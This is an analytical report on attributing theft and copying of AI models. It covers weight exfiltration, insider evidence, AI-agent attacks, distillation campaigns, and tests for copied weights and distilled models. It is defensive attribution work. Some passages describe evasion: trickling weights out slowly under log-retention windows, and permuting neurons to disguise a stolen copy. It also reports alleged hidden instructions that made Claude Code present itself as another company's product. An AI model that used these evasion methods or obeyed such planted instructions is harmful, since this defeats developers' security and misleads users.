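Language is even weaker evidence. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attacker as "Chinese-speaking", a weaker claim than the one in its title, since plenty of Chinese speakers live outside China. AI has also made it easy to imitate a native speaker, so an attacker can plant a linguistic false flag, meaning evidence that makes the attack look like someone else's work, with little more than a sentence in a prompt. In August 2026, Google investigated a propaganda platform whose operators had models copy local dialects and slang and add "intentional typos", according to Help Net Security.

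The choice of target is harder to fake, because an attacker who goes after the wrong victims wastes the operation. In its 2025 case, OpenAI relied partly on the targeting of Taiwan's semiconductor sector when it wrote that the activity looked like work for Chinese intelligence. The targeting of an AI developer is weaker evidence of who the attacker is, because so many actors want what these companies have. CrowdStrike says that China-linked groups steal AI capabilities "they cannot build fast enough on their own" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). That motive is plausible for a Chinese intelligence service, but equally plausible for a private company that is behind its competitors, in China or elsewhere.

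What an intruder looks for after getting in is better evidence of motive than how they got in. Extortionists tend to want customer records, backups and anything embarrassing, whereas a competitor would want training code and the results of failed experiments. In incident 4, almost any attacker could have used the poisoned package at Developer D. If D found from its logs that the intruder had searched for training schedules and ignored the payroll, an extortion gang would be less likely. It would still be possible, because extortionists have started to take AI research too.

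### Signs that someone took the weights

In incident 5, someone read the storage that holds Developer B's weights. Storage systems can log every read, with the account, file, time, address and number of bytes. Cloud customers often have to turn this logging on and pay for it, because busy storage produces so many entries. If B had turned it on, it can add up the bytes the account read. If the weights file is 1 terabyte and the account read 40 gigabytes, at most 4 per cent of the model could have left through that account, which is too little for a thief to run it.

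Before sending out a large file, thieves usually copy it to a machine they control inside the network, split it into pieces, and encrypt or rename the pieces. This preparation, called staging, leaves traces such as disks that suddenly fill up, unexplained archives and copying jobs that run for hours.

Then comes the transfer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or one terabyte. That is 8 trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 100 million bits each second, so the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Other cases follow by the same division:

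| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 7 minutes |
| 30 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 30 gigabytes | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |

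The size of the transfer helps defenders because very few people have a reason to send a terabyte to an unfamiliar address, and encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its size. Someone has time to notice a 22-hour transfer and cut the connection, but 13 minutes is too short for that unless the developer limits outgoing traffic automatically.

A thief can shrink the signal by moving less data. Ordinary compression saves relatively little, because trained weights look almost random. Rounding each number to half a byte saves much more but lowers the model's quality somewhat. The thief may find a rounded version ready-made, since developers use them to run models more cheaply. The thief could also take a smaller model, which is worth less but can be copied out in about an hour.

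A thief can also try to avoid detection by copying the data slowly. A terabyte spread over 90 days comes to about 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly 1 megabit a second, about what a video call uses. The thief has to keep access for three months, and a defender who totals the traffic to each destination could still notice the transfer. But if the developer keeps traffic logs for only 30 days, investigators will see at most a third of it and may think the theft failed.

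Some thefts don't use the developer's internet connection. A thief who rents storage from the developer's cloud provider can move the file to their own account inside the provider's network. An insider can carry out several terabytes on a pocket-sized drive. AI developers also move terabytes between their own data centres every day, so an alarm based on volume alone would go off constantly. A useful alarm also has to be based on who started the transfer and where the data is going.

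The evidence left by a single intrusion is better at showing what happened than who did it. The theft of a complete copy of a frontier model suggests that the thief can run it or knows a buyer who can. That makes a lone hobbyist less likely, but suitable machines are available to rent.

### When the suspect works for the developer

A valid account leaves the same log entries whether its owner or a thief is using it. In incident 5, B therefore has to compare the contractor's logins with other records, such as door badge logs, the identity of the laptop that connected and the contractor's calendar. If an unknown laptop read the weights while the contractor was on a flight, someone else had the password. If the contractor's laptop read them at the contractor's desk, an insider is more likely, though malware on the laptop could leave the same records.

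Other evidence lies outside the office. Undeclared work for a rival is especially strong evidence because it provides both a motive and a recipient, and it is part of the US case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. Employers can find some of this work in company registers, online CVs and conference programmes. They usually need the police to trace payments, because the police can get bank records that go back years. Unexplained wealth is weaker evidence at an AI developer than elsewhere because many staff have sold valuable shares.

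Investigators can easily overrate travel as evidence. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, and 300 of them, including the thief, visited a certain country last year. Travel alone leaves 300 suspects, 299 of them innocent. If only 40 staff could read the weights, and they travelled at the same rate as everyone else, six suspects remain. Evidence that one of the six was secretly working for an employer in that country would then matter far more than the trip. An investigator who starts with the 300 travellers instead of the 40 people with access will spend most of the time on people who travelled for innocent reasons, such as visiting family.

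### SweetSpecter

OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) is the most detailed public account of a suspected foreign group targeting an AI developer's staff. In May 2024 a "credible source" told OpenAI that the source's security team had seen a group known as SweetSpecter sending malicious emails to some OpenAI employees, at their work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attachment, "some problems.zip", and clicked on the file inside would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st RAT started in the background, letting the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their work inboxes.

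OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers and addresses as the campaign. The account holders had asked how to find systems with a well-known flaw in the Log4j software, how to break into a car manufacturer's systems, and which attachment names would get past filters. They had also asked for variations on a job recruitment message.

The shared infrastructure connects the emails to the accounts, and the questions show that the account holders were preparing attacks, but neither establishes where these people were. Relying on its source's assessment, OpenAI wrote that the accounts "likely belonged to a suspected China-based adversary". OpenAI was tentative about both whether the accounts belonged to SweetSpecter and whether SweetSpecter is in China. The statement gives a location but no employer, so it is not a claim about the Chinese state.

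OpenAI did not name the source of the tip (The Washington Times, 2024). The security firm Proofpoint supplied a picture of the email, but that does not prove it was the source. Readers therefore can't tell whether the source had independent evidence or was repeating earlier public reports about the group. The choice of target did little to support the attribution. SweetSpecter's previously reported targets were political bodies in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and OpenAI believed this was the first time anyone had publicly identified a US AI company among them. China has repeatedly denied US allegations of this kind and accuses others of smear campaigns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Group Tried to Phish Its Employees* (2024).

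The case is fairly good evidence that the same actor phished OpenAI's staff and used its product. It is weaker evidence that the actor was Chinese, though the source may well have had evidence that OpenAI could not publish.

### What usually only governments can add

Companies see their own networks and whatever their customers and partners share. Intelligence services can also intercept a phone call in which an operator receives orders, recruit someone who works in the operator's office, or break into the attacker's computers. A company that broke into those computers would be committing a crime in most countries.

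The Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, in 2014, according to a joint investigation by the newspaper de Volkskrant and the broadcaster Nieuwsuur. The Moscow Times' *Dutch Spies Exposed Russian Hackers in US Election Meddling Report* reports that about ten people worked for the group in a university building near Red Square. According to IBTimes UK's *Dutch intelligence agency spied on and took photos of Russia-linked Cozy Bear*, the Dutch also took over a security camera and photographed everyone who came and went.

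The AIVD compared the pictures with photographs of known Russian agents and concluded with high confidence that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service led the group. In summer 2015, the AIVD watched the group attack the US Democratic National Committee and move emails to its own servers. Dark Reading's *Dutch Intel Agency Reportedly Helped US Attribute DNC Hack to Russia* reports both details.

The victim's logs could not have provided those photographs. With them, investigators could link the machines to people and the people to an employer, which is where most private investigations get stuck. The match still depended on the AIVD already having pictures of Russian agents, so a group of newly hired contractors might not have matched anyone.

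The public has to trust the newspapers' six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The Dutch interior minister declined to discuss the report, and the Kremlin denied any involvement. The public usually cannot examine such evidence, because an intelligence service that publishes its photographs loses access to the camera.

Private researchers occasionally get similar material when attackers are careless, but a company can't rely on this when planning an investigation. The Chinese start-up that sold hacking tools, for example, left thousands of screenshots of its work on a public shared drive, where researchers found them.

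### When AI agents do the work

In October 2026 Microsoft accused Storm-0940 of using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to probe and attack networks, against hundreds of organisations. The group stole credentials belonging to cloud applications of the IT company ConnectWise and used them to try to get into more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. It is uncertain how the group stole the credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*.

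Such an attack lacks several of the usual clues to a person's identity. Agents can work around the clock, so the timing of their activity doesn't reveal anyone's working hours. They went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which reflects a list rather than a person's habits. The program, ARTEX, doesn't identify the attacker either, because many groups have used it. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that the FBI attributes its use to "a variety of malicious cyber actors". CrowdStrike, for instance, found signs of it in separate attacks on South Korean financial institutions.

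Malicious code is also becoming harder to link to a particular author. Google's November 2026 report describes attack programs that have a model write new malware for each use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. A sample that appears only once can't match anything in a collection of earlier malware. Lawfare describes a group, SilkParasite, that uses AI to write more families of malware, so that exposing one does the group less harm and investigators find it harder to connect the rest.

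However, agents also leave evidence that human hackers seldom did. Google found that current attack programs "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable marks in network traffic and code. Agents need written instructions, too. The criminal server with the 23,800 secrets held files of instructions and background knowledge for the agents, and a folder for their memory. An investigator who finds such files may be able to read what the operator wanted instead of inferring it from commands.

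This evidence needs care because a language model may have written some of the text. On the server from Google's November report that attacked newly patched websites, the configuration file contained a comment in Russian with an instruction to enter the model keys "here, not in the chat", according to NTN24. Coding assistants give their users instructions in this style. If a model wrote the comment, its phrasing can't reveal anything about the operator's education or dialect.

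Instructions inside malware can also mislead investigators when different attackers use the same tool. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group catalogued FRUITSHELL, a publicly available remote-control tool with prompts written into its code. Two victims who find identical FRUITSHELL prompts may therefore have been attacked by different groups.

The largest new source of evidence is the AI provider's own logs. A provider can see what an attacker asked and in what order, and which address and payment card they used. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) argues that AI companies see a stage of attackers' work that others miss, between obtaining email accounts and releasing the finished product. Its example is STORM-2035, an Iranian propaganda operation. Microsoft had exposed some of the operation's websites. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts run by the same people, who were also writing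 posts for an Instagram account. Meta then connected that account to a 2021 Iranian campaign, a link nobody had made public before.

Provider logs may also preserve traces of human decisions. Even in GTG-1002, a largely automated campaign run through Anthropic's Claude, operators approved the key steps, according to Lawfare. But to get these logs, investigators must first know that an AI model was involved and which company to ask. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods.

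### Do Chinese models hide the attacker?

In *Dark models* (2026), Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that attacks with Chinese AI models are harder to trace and stop than attacks with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because the Chinese companies do not report criminal use of their products. One of his examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, which the Israeli security firm Dream described as nearly autonomous. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not determine which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit.

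Lee is probably right that investigators lose a source of evidence, but the companies' silence is only part of the reason. If attackers use DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek has logs it could report. If they download an open model and run it on their own machines, DeepSeek has no logs, and neither would an American company whose open model was used the same way. According to ynet's *גוגל*, UNC6508, the group that targets AI research in North America, runs open models inside its victims' clouds, where no provider can monitor them. Morris notes in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy has rejected the hacking allegations.

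Losing the provider's logs may not prevent attribution. Microsoft named Storm-0940 on 21 October 2026, a week after the end of a password-guessing campaign that it also blamed on the group. ARTEX can work with any model, but the evidence Microsoft cited did not depend on knowing which one. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that indicators found during the investigation tied the password guessing to the abuse of ConnectWise's credentials. The agents also kept signing in from the same range of addresses, which a careful human might have changed.

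China's embassy in Washington responded by opposing "smears and attacks against China under the excuse of cybersecurity issues", according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Says Chinese Hackers Used AI Tool To Breach ConnectWise*. Microsoft also has an interest in the case, since the attackers got into its customers' accounts. ConnectWise reviewed the evidence and reached the same conclusion, but its review was not independent because it was a victim and was working with Microsoft.

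Lee's material includes another counterexample. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models. It could name several of the groups because it had obtained scripts and logs from their operations, without help from DeepSeek. In SweetSpecter's case, the provider had complete logs and good reason to use them, but an outside source identified the group.

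These examples may make attribution look more successful than it usually is, because companies seldom publish their failed attempts. The Taiwanese case could be more typical. The agents are also noisy for now, which helps investigators, but Google expects that to change. A group that ran an open model on its own servers and changed addresses for every victim would leave little evidence beyond its choice of targets and a record of what it took.

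## Evidence that a model was copied

A distillation campaign needs no break-in, so it leaves few of the usual traces of an intrusion. Investigators can look for evidence in the requests, which only the provider sees, and in the model later trained on the answers, which outsiders can sometimes test. Testing a suspected copy also helps after a theft of weights, which involves no suspicious requests to the model.

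### Finding the accounts that belong together

Individual accounts in a campaign can look ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. An exchange is a prompt and its answer, so the average account sent about 700 prompts, which a busy programmer might send in a few weeks.

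Providers look for features that many accounts share. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that a program was spreading the work among them. Repeated prompts are another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a template telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless once but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The joint advisory also lists similar registration details and new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Constant overnight use is a weaker clue, because honest customers also leave coding agents running.

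Combining these clues matters because almost all accounts are innocent. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of them in a campaign, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the campaign accounts and 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 900 campaign accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. If the provider then keeps only flagged accounts that share a payment card with at least 20 others, and this leaves 800 campaign accounts and 100 innocent ones, the share rises to 89 per cent.

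The second step fails if innocent customers also share cards, as a reseller's customers do. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so people there buy it through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and pass on their customers' requests. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed with unrelated requests. The shared cards and addresses identify only the proxy, which may have thousands of customers.

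Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, shows how shared accounts can make requests hard to attribute. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An analyst who grouped accounts only by payment card or address could have attributed all three companies' requests to one company. To separate them, the provider has to compare the requests themselves, such as their templates, their subject and the software that sent them.

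### From a group of accounts to a company

In February Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It cited network addresses, infrastructure, request metadata (information that accompanies a prompt, other than its text) and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors.

Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

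The match between metadata and named staff is by far the strongest of these pieces of evidence, if Anthropic has interpreted the metadata correctly. One researcher's private use of Claude would not explain hundreds of coordinated accounts running the same templates. The quick move to a new model is weaker evidence, since ordinary customers also try new models on the first day.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, over periods of very different lengths, so the daily averages are easier to compare:

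| Company | Exchanges, more than | Period in 2026 | Average per day, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million prompts a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about one prompt per account every 100 seconds, day and night. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 questions through 5,380 accounts. That is fewer than six per account per day, too few to exceed any sensible limit on individual accounts.

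The content of some requests also showed their purpose, which is far better evidence of intent than a large number of prompts. Alibaba's requests included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering, which makes the reasoning easy to extract and train on. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic had evidence of the training as well as the questions.

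The evidence about the other company, MiniMax, is less conclusive. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and infers that the aim was to collect customers' exchanges with those models. That may well be right, but companies also resell American models in China simply to make money.

### What OpenAI and Google reported

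In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from US models for distillation. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a passage about Chinese companies' use of unauthorised resellers, and The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reports that the letter also mentions university laboratories.

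Just Security treats OpenAI's letter as corroboration of Anthropic's account. The letter does strengthen that account, because OpenAI has its own logs, but the two companies' conclusions may not be fully independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers and that some of its attributions drew on what industry partners had seen. If one company told the other which proxy belonged to DeepSeek, any mistake in that identification would appear in both accounts.

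Google claimed less about the operation it reported in February, and named no company or country. The operation sent more than 100,000 prompts and told Gemini to keep its reasoning in the user's language. Google Threat Intelligence Group inferred from this instruction and the breadth of the questions that the operation was an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's September figure of more than 100 million prompts in one operation does not identify the sender, but it suggests that Google faces copying on the same scale as Anthropic.

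| Claim | Observed | Inferred | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Accounts, payments, prompts, metadata | Three companies ran the campaigns to train their models | Staff profiles and release dates, but not the logs |
| Anthropic, September | The same kinds of data, plus training work done with Claude and forwarded customer questions | The answers improved particular models, such as Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 | Those models, where the companies publish them |
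| OpenAI, February | Accounts and code linked to DeepSeek employees | DeepSeek trains its models on the answers | Very little |
| Google, February | Prompts with a common instruction | Someone wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning | Very little |

The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies Anthropic had named in February had replied publicly or to the press, and DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Reuters' story on the September report, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), includes no reply from the companies. China's embassy in Washington has denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according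 to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The companies' silence is not an admission, particularly when a company has not seen the logs it would have to rebut.

### Innocent explanations

Reselling access to a model produces many of the same signs as distillation. A report quoted by ASIS International found vendors openly selling access to Claude on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where the top listings showed 50,000 transactions. These vendors' customers would appear in the logs as pools of accounts with false identities, shared payment details and addresses outside China, even though most of them probably want help with their code or homework.

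Ordinary businesses also send repetitive prompts. An insurer that uses Claude to summarise claims might send one template a million times a month, but its prompts would contain real claims. A distiller tends to want many different tasks, full reasoning and answers in a format suited to training.

Benchmarking, or testing a model on standard questions, is harder to tell apart from a small copying campaign. Ten tests of 3,000 questions each, run five times, come to 150,000 exchanges, the volume Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Researchers often have one model grade another's answers, and grading was among the tasks Anthropic listed as suspicious. But DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and the accounts were fraudulent, which is less consistent with benchmarking. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are too many for any normal benchmark.

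Even when a model was distilled from another, the distillation may have been legitimate. Developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and outside researchers distil commercial models for their studies. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, said that people largely accept distillation for research if the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor. She saw "strong evidence" that Chinese companies distil American models, but the evidence she cited came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so her judgement is not independent confirmation. She also said that public information does not show how much distillation has helped Chinese developers, and warned that measures against it would probably flag some legitimate use.

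CNAS (2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as unauthorised extraction at scale for a foreign adversary or for entities under its jurisdiction or direction. This leaves out copying for companies in friendly countries, so a French start-up that copied Claude in the same way would not count. A tally of adversarial distillation therefore can't show that most copying comes from China.

### Comparing weights

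If someone publishes a model built from stolen weights, testers can compare its weights with the original's. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training it, and two models that start from different random numbers normally end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. But training a stolen model a little further changes most of its weights only slightly.

A simple test is to treat the same part of each model as a long list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated lists of a million random numbers, the similarity is typically within about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001, of zero, so chance could not plausibly explain a similarity of 0.5.

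Trained weights are not purely random, so testers can use the models themselves to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a tester can shuffle one model's neurons 999 times and measure its similarity to the other model each time. If the original order gives a better match than every shuffle, the probability of such a result with independently trained models is 1 in 1,000.

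A thief can exploit the same fact to disguise a copy. Suppose a layer turns its input x into W₂f(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f acts on each neuron separately. If P is a table that reorders the neurons, and Pᵀ reverses the reordering, then

(W₂Pᵀ) f(PW₁x) = W₂f(W₁x)

The disguised model gives exactly the same answers, but comparing the lists number by number no longer reveals a match. Testers can pair up the neurons first, or compare quantities that don't depend on the neurons' order, such as the singular values of W₁, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions.

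Both methods need access to the suspect model's weights, so they don't work if a thief runs the stolen model privately. They also don't detect distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, because the new model doesn't copy the original's weights.

### Traces of a teacher in a student's answers

Distillation leaves traces in the student model's behaviour. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for these traces by comparing the suspected student model with an earlier version of the same model. One member of the team works at OpenAI.

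The test compares how well the suspect model and its earlier version predict the answers of possible teachers. Suppose the earlier version has an average error of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and the suspect has 0.90. On teacher B's answers, the errors are 0.80 and 0.75. The suspect's error is lower on B's answers than on A's, but perhaps only because B's prose is simple and predictable. Its improvement over the earlier version is 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B, so A is the more likely teacher. The score for each answer is ℓ(earlier) − ℓ(suspect), where ℓ is the error, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each successive word or piece of a word.

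To test the method, the researchers trained 24 students, using four base models, three teachers and two sets of questions. They kept the 19 whose performance had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the earlier version, the suspect's error alone identified the right teacher for only 29 per cent of the students taught by one teacher and none of those taught by the other two. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

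A method with a true error rate of about 15 per cent would still get all 19 students right about one time in 20, so the perfect score does not rule out an error rate that high. The students were also easier cases than most real suspects, because each had a single teacher and no later training. Rawat and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models may have several teachers, which may themselves have learned from one another. When they applied the method to QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, the best match was DeepSeek's R1, so American companies are not the only possible sources of a Chinese model's training data.

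Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested which traces of copying survive further training. Their method, SCOUT, needs only the text of the models' answers. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and compares the suspect model's counts with those of each candidate teacher. It then corrects for how similar the candidates are to one another, so that a teacher with a very ordinary style doesn't match every suspect.

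The researchers examined 12 public models descended from two models that had been trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. Various groups had trained the 12 further, ten of them without any more of R1's answers. SCOUT correctly identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, whether the test questions were about mathematics or everyday conversation. Rawat's method also got all 12 right on mathematics, but it got none right on one set of conversation questions and four on the other. When the researchers gave Rawat's method an already distilled model as the "earlier version", it got only three right on mathematics, because the comparison then mostly measured changes made after the distillation.

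These results suggest that a thief can't easily train away a teacher's style. However, the 12 models come from only two parent models and one teacher, so they are less varied than 12 unrelated models would be. SCOUT also cleared the only two models in the comparison that had not learned from R1, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all innocent models would clear both one time in four. Investigators would need to try such a test on many more innocent models before relying on it to accuse a company.

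SCOUT can also identify no teacher. Jang and colleagues stress that this result means only that the current evidence supports no candidate, and that a candidate may still have supplied answers at an earlier stage. Successive versions of the same model may be too alike to tell apart, so a test might point to Claude without establishing which version.

Copying is harder to trace when a student model has learned from several teacher models. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces individual sentences of a student's reasoning by comparing the probabilities that different models give them. This method could distinguish R1 from a false teacher "to some extent", but the paper predicts that it would identify only part of each teacher's contribution when there are several.

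Who can run a test also depends on the access it requires. Rawat's test needs the suspect's probabilities, which anyone can calculate if the weights are public. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) instead tests whether the teacher gives higher scores to the suspect's answers than to other models' answers. Anthropic could run this test with Claude as the teacher even if the suspect were available only as a chatbot, but outsiders couldn't repeat it without access to Claude's internal scores.

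Outsiders could partly test Anthropic's claim about Alibaba by comparing newer Qwen models whose weights are public with an older Qwen model, to see whether the newer ones had moved closer to Claude's answers. Such a shift would support Anthropic's account, but the absence of one would be harder to interpret, because Claude now shows customers only summaries of its reasoning, while Alibaba allegedly trained on fuller versions.

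### Marks planted in advance

A provider can make copying easier to detect by watermarking its model's answers. In a common method, a secret key determines which words count as "green", and the model slightly favours those words. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the green words and find more than chance would produce.

A student model trained on watermarked answers can pick up the watermark. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested this for a thief who steals a watermarked model, distils it into a smaller one and publishes the smaller model's text. The defender detected the watermark in 79 or 81 per cent of texts, depending on the teacher model. For students of an unmarked model, the false positive rates were 1.4 and 1.3 per cent. A text from a student of the watermarked model is therefore about 60 times as likely to test positive as one from a student of an unmarked model. Further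 positive texts from the same student would add less evidence than this ratio suggests, because whatever causes a false positive in one may affect the others.

The thief may have little reason to suspect a watermark. In an experiment in *Watermark Basins* (2026), student models trained on watermarked answers did as well on two mathematics tests as one trained on unmarked answers. But the provider must add the watermark before the copying starts, and Rawat and colleagues cite research in which further training often weakened or removed the watermark.

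A provider could also connect the requests to the finished model by watermarking its answers with a different key for each suspicious pool of accounts. If a published model later showed the watermark of one pool, the provider would know which pool had collected the answers. The provider would still have to establish that the company behind the model had run that pool instead of buying its transcripts from someone else.

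### Why a model that says it is Claude proves little

Users sometimes ask a Chinese model its name and get the answer "Claude". A few years ago this would have been good evidence of distillation, because little text other than Claude's own outputs contained such statements. It is weaker evidence now, because the web contains many conversations with Claude, and any developer that trains on web text may collect them by accident.

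Suppose 60 per cent of models distilled from Claude sometimes say they are Claude, and an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular model was distilled from it. If only 1 per cent of other models sometimes say the same, that answer is 60 times as likely from a distilled model, and hearing it should raise the analyst's estimate to 98 per cent. If 40 per cent of other models do, the answer is only 1.5 times as likely from a distilled model, and the estimate should rise to 60 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show how the evidence weakens as text containing that answer spreads.

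The name a model gives can also come from outside the model. People run Chinese models inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and a tool's instructions can set the name a model gives. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, some customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were using Claude. The answer "Claude" would then have been true, but it would not have been evidence of how Moonshot or DeepSeek had trained their own models.

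A model that never calls itself Claude may still have been copied from Claude, since a careful distiller can delete the name from the training data. MiniMax may have tried to keep the name out of Claude's outputs in the first place. According to SecureWorld, the joint advisory accuses MiniMax of using hidden instructions to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

### From a copy to a culprit

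Even a perfect test of the finished model would identify only where its training data or weights came from. A company whose model writes like Claude may have run thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, bought transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, downloaded a public collection of answers, or trained on another company's model that had learned from Claude. All of these can leave the same traits in the company's model.

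Matching weights are stronger evidence of a copy but have a similar limit: they don't show who took it. Suppose that, five months after incident 5 of the invented series, an unknown company publishes a model whose weights match Developer B's. B knows that a copy left its control. If B saves its weights regularly during training, it can look for the saved version that matches best and rule out any theft before that version existed. But the company may have bought the file from a criminal or received it from an employee of B, and the copy may not have left during incident 5. To find out who took it, and whether anyone ordered them to, B has to compare its access logs with other incidents.

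## Linking separate incidents to one actor

Attackers reuse malware, servers and methods because replacing them takes time and money. A group that attacks two AI developers in two months will probably use some of the same tools on both. But unrelated groups also share tools, so before analysts link two incidents, they have to judge how likely different actors would be to leave the same traces.

### The Diamond Model

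Security firms often organise this work with a scheme from a US Department of Defense report, *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* by Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013). The model divides an intrusion into events. In each event, an adversary uses a capability, such as a piece of malware, over some infrastructure, such as a rented server, against a victim. These four features are the corners of the diamond. Most are unknown when an investigation starts, and the lines between them show how an analyst can use a known feature to find an unknown one.

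Moving along the lines is called pivoting. Caltagirone and colleagues give an example with five steps:

1. A company finds malware on its network.
2. Analysts take the malware apart and find the domain name from which it receives commands.
3. They look up the network address behind the domain.
4. They search the company's firewall logs for other machines that contacted this address.
5. They check who registered the address, which may identify the adversary.

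Domain registration records often fail to identify attackers, because attackers register under false details. But when several domains share the same false details, those details still connect them. In one investigation, a team called Command Five used registration records to find many more domains, including some that the attackers had not used in the attack.

Developer A could pivot from incident 1 of the invented series by searching a shared malware collection for other files signed with the loader's certificate. If Developer B had uploaded its sample, A would find incident 2. B's sample might contact a server that A didn't know about, and A could then search its own logs for that server. A pivot can also mislead A if a hosting company has put hundreds of customers on one address, because the victims it finds may be those of an unrelated actor.

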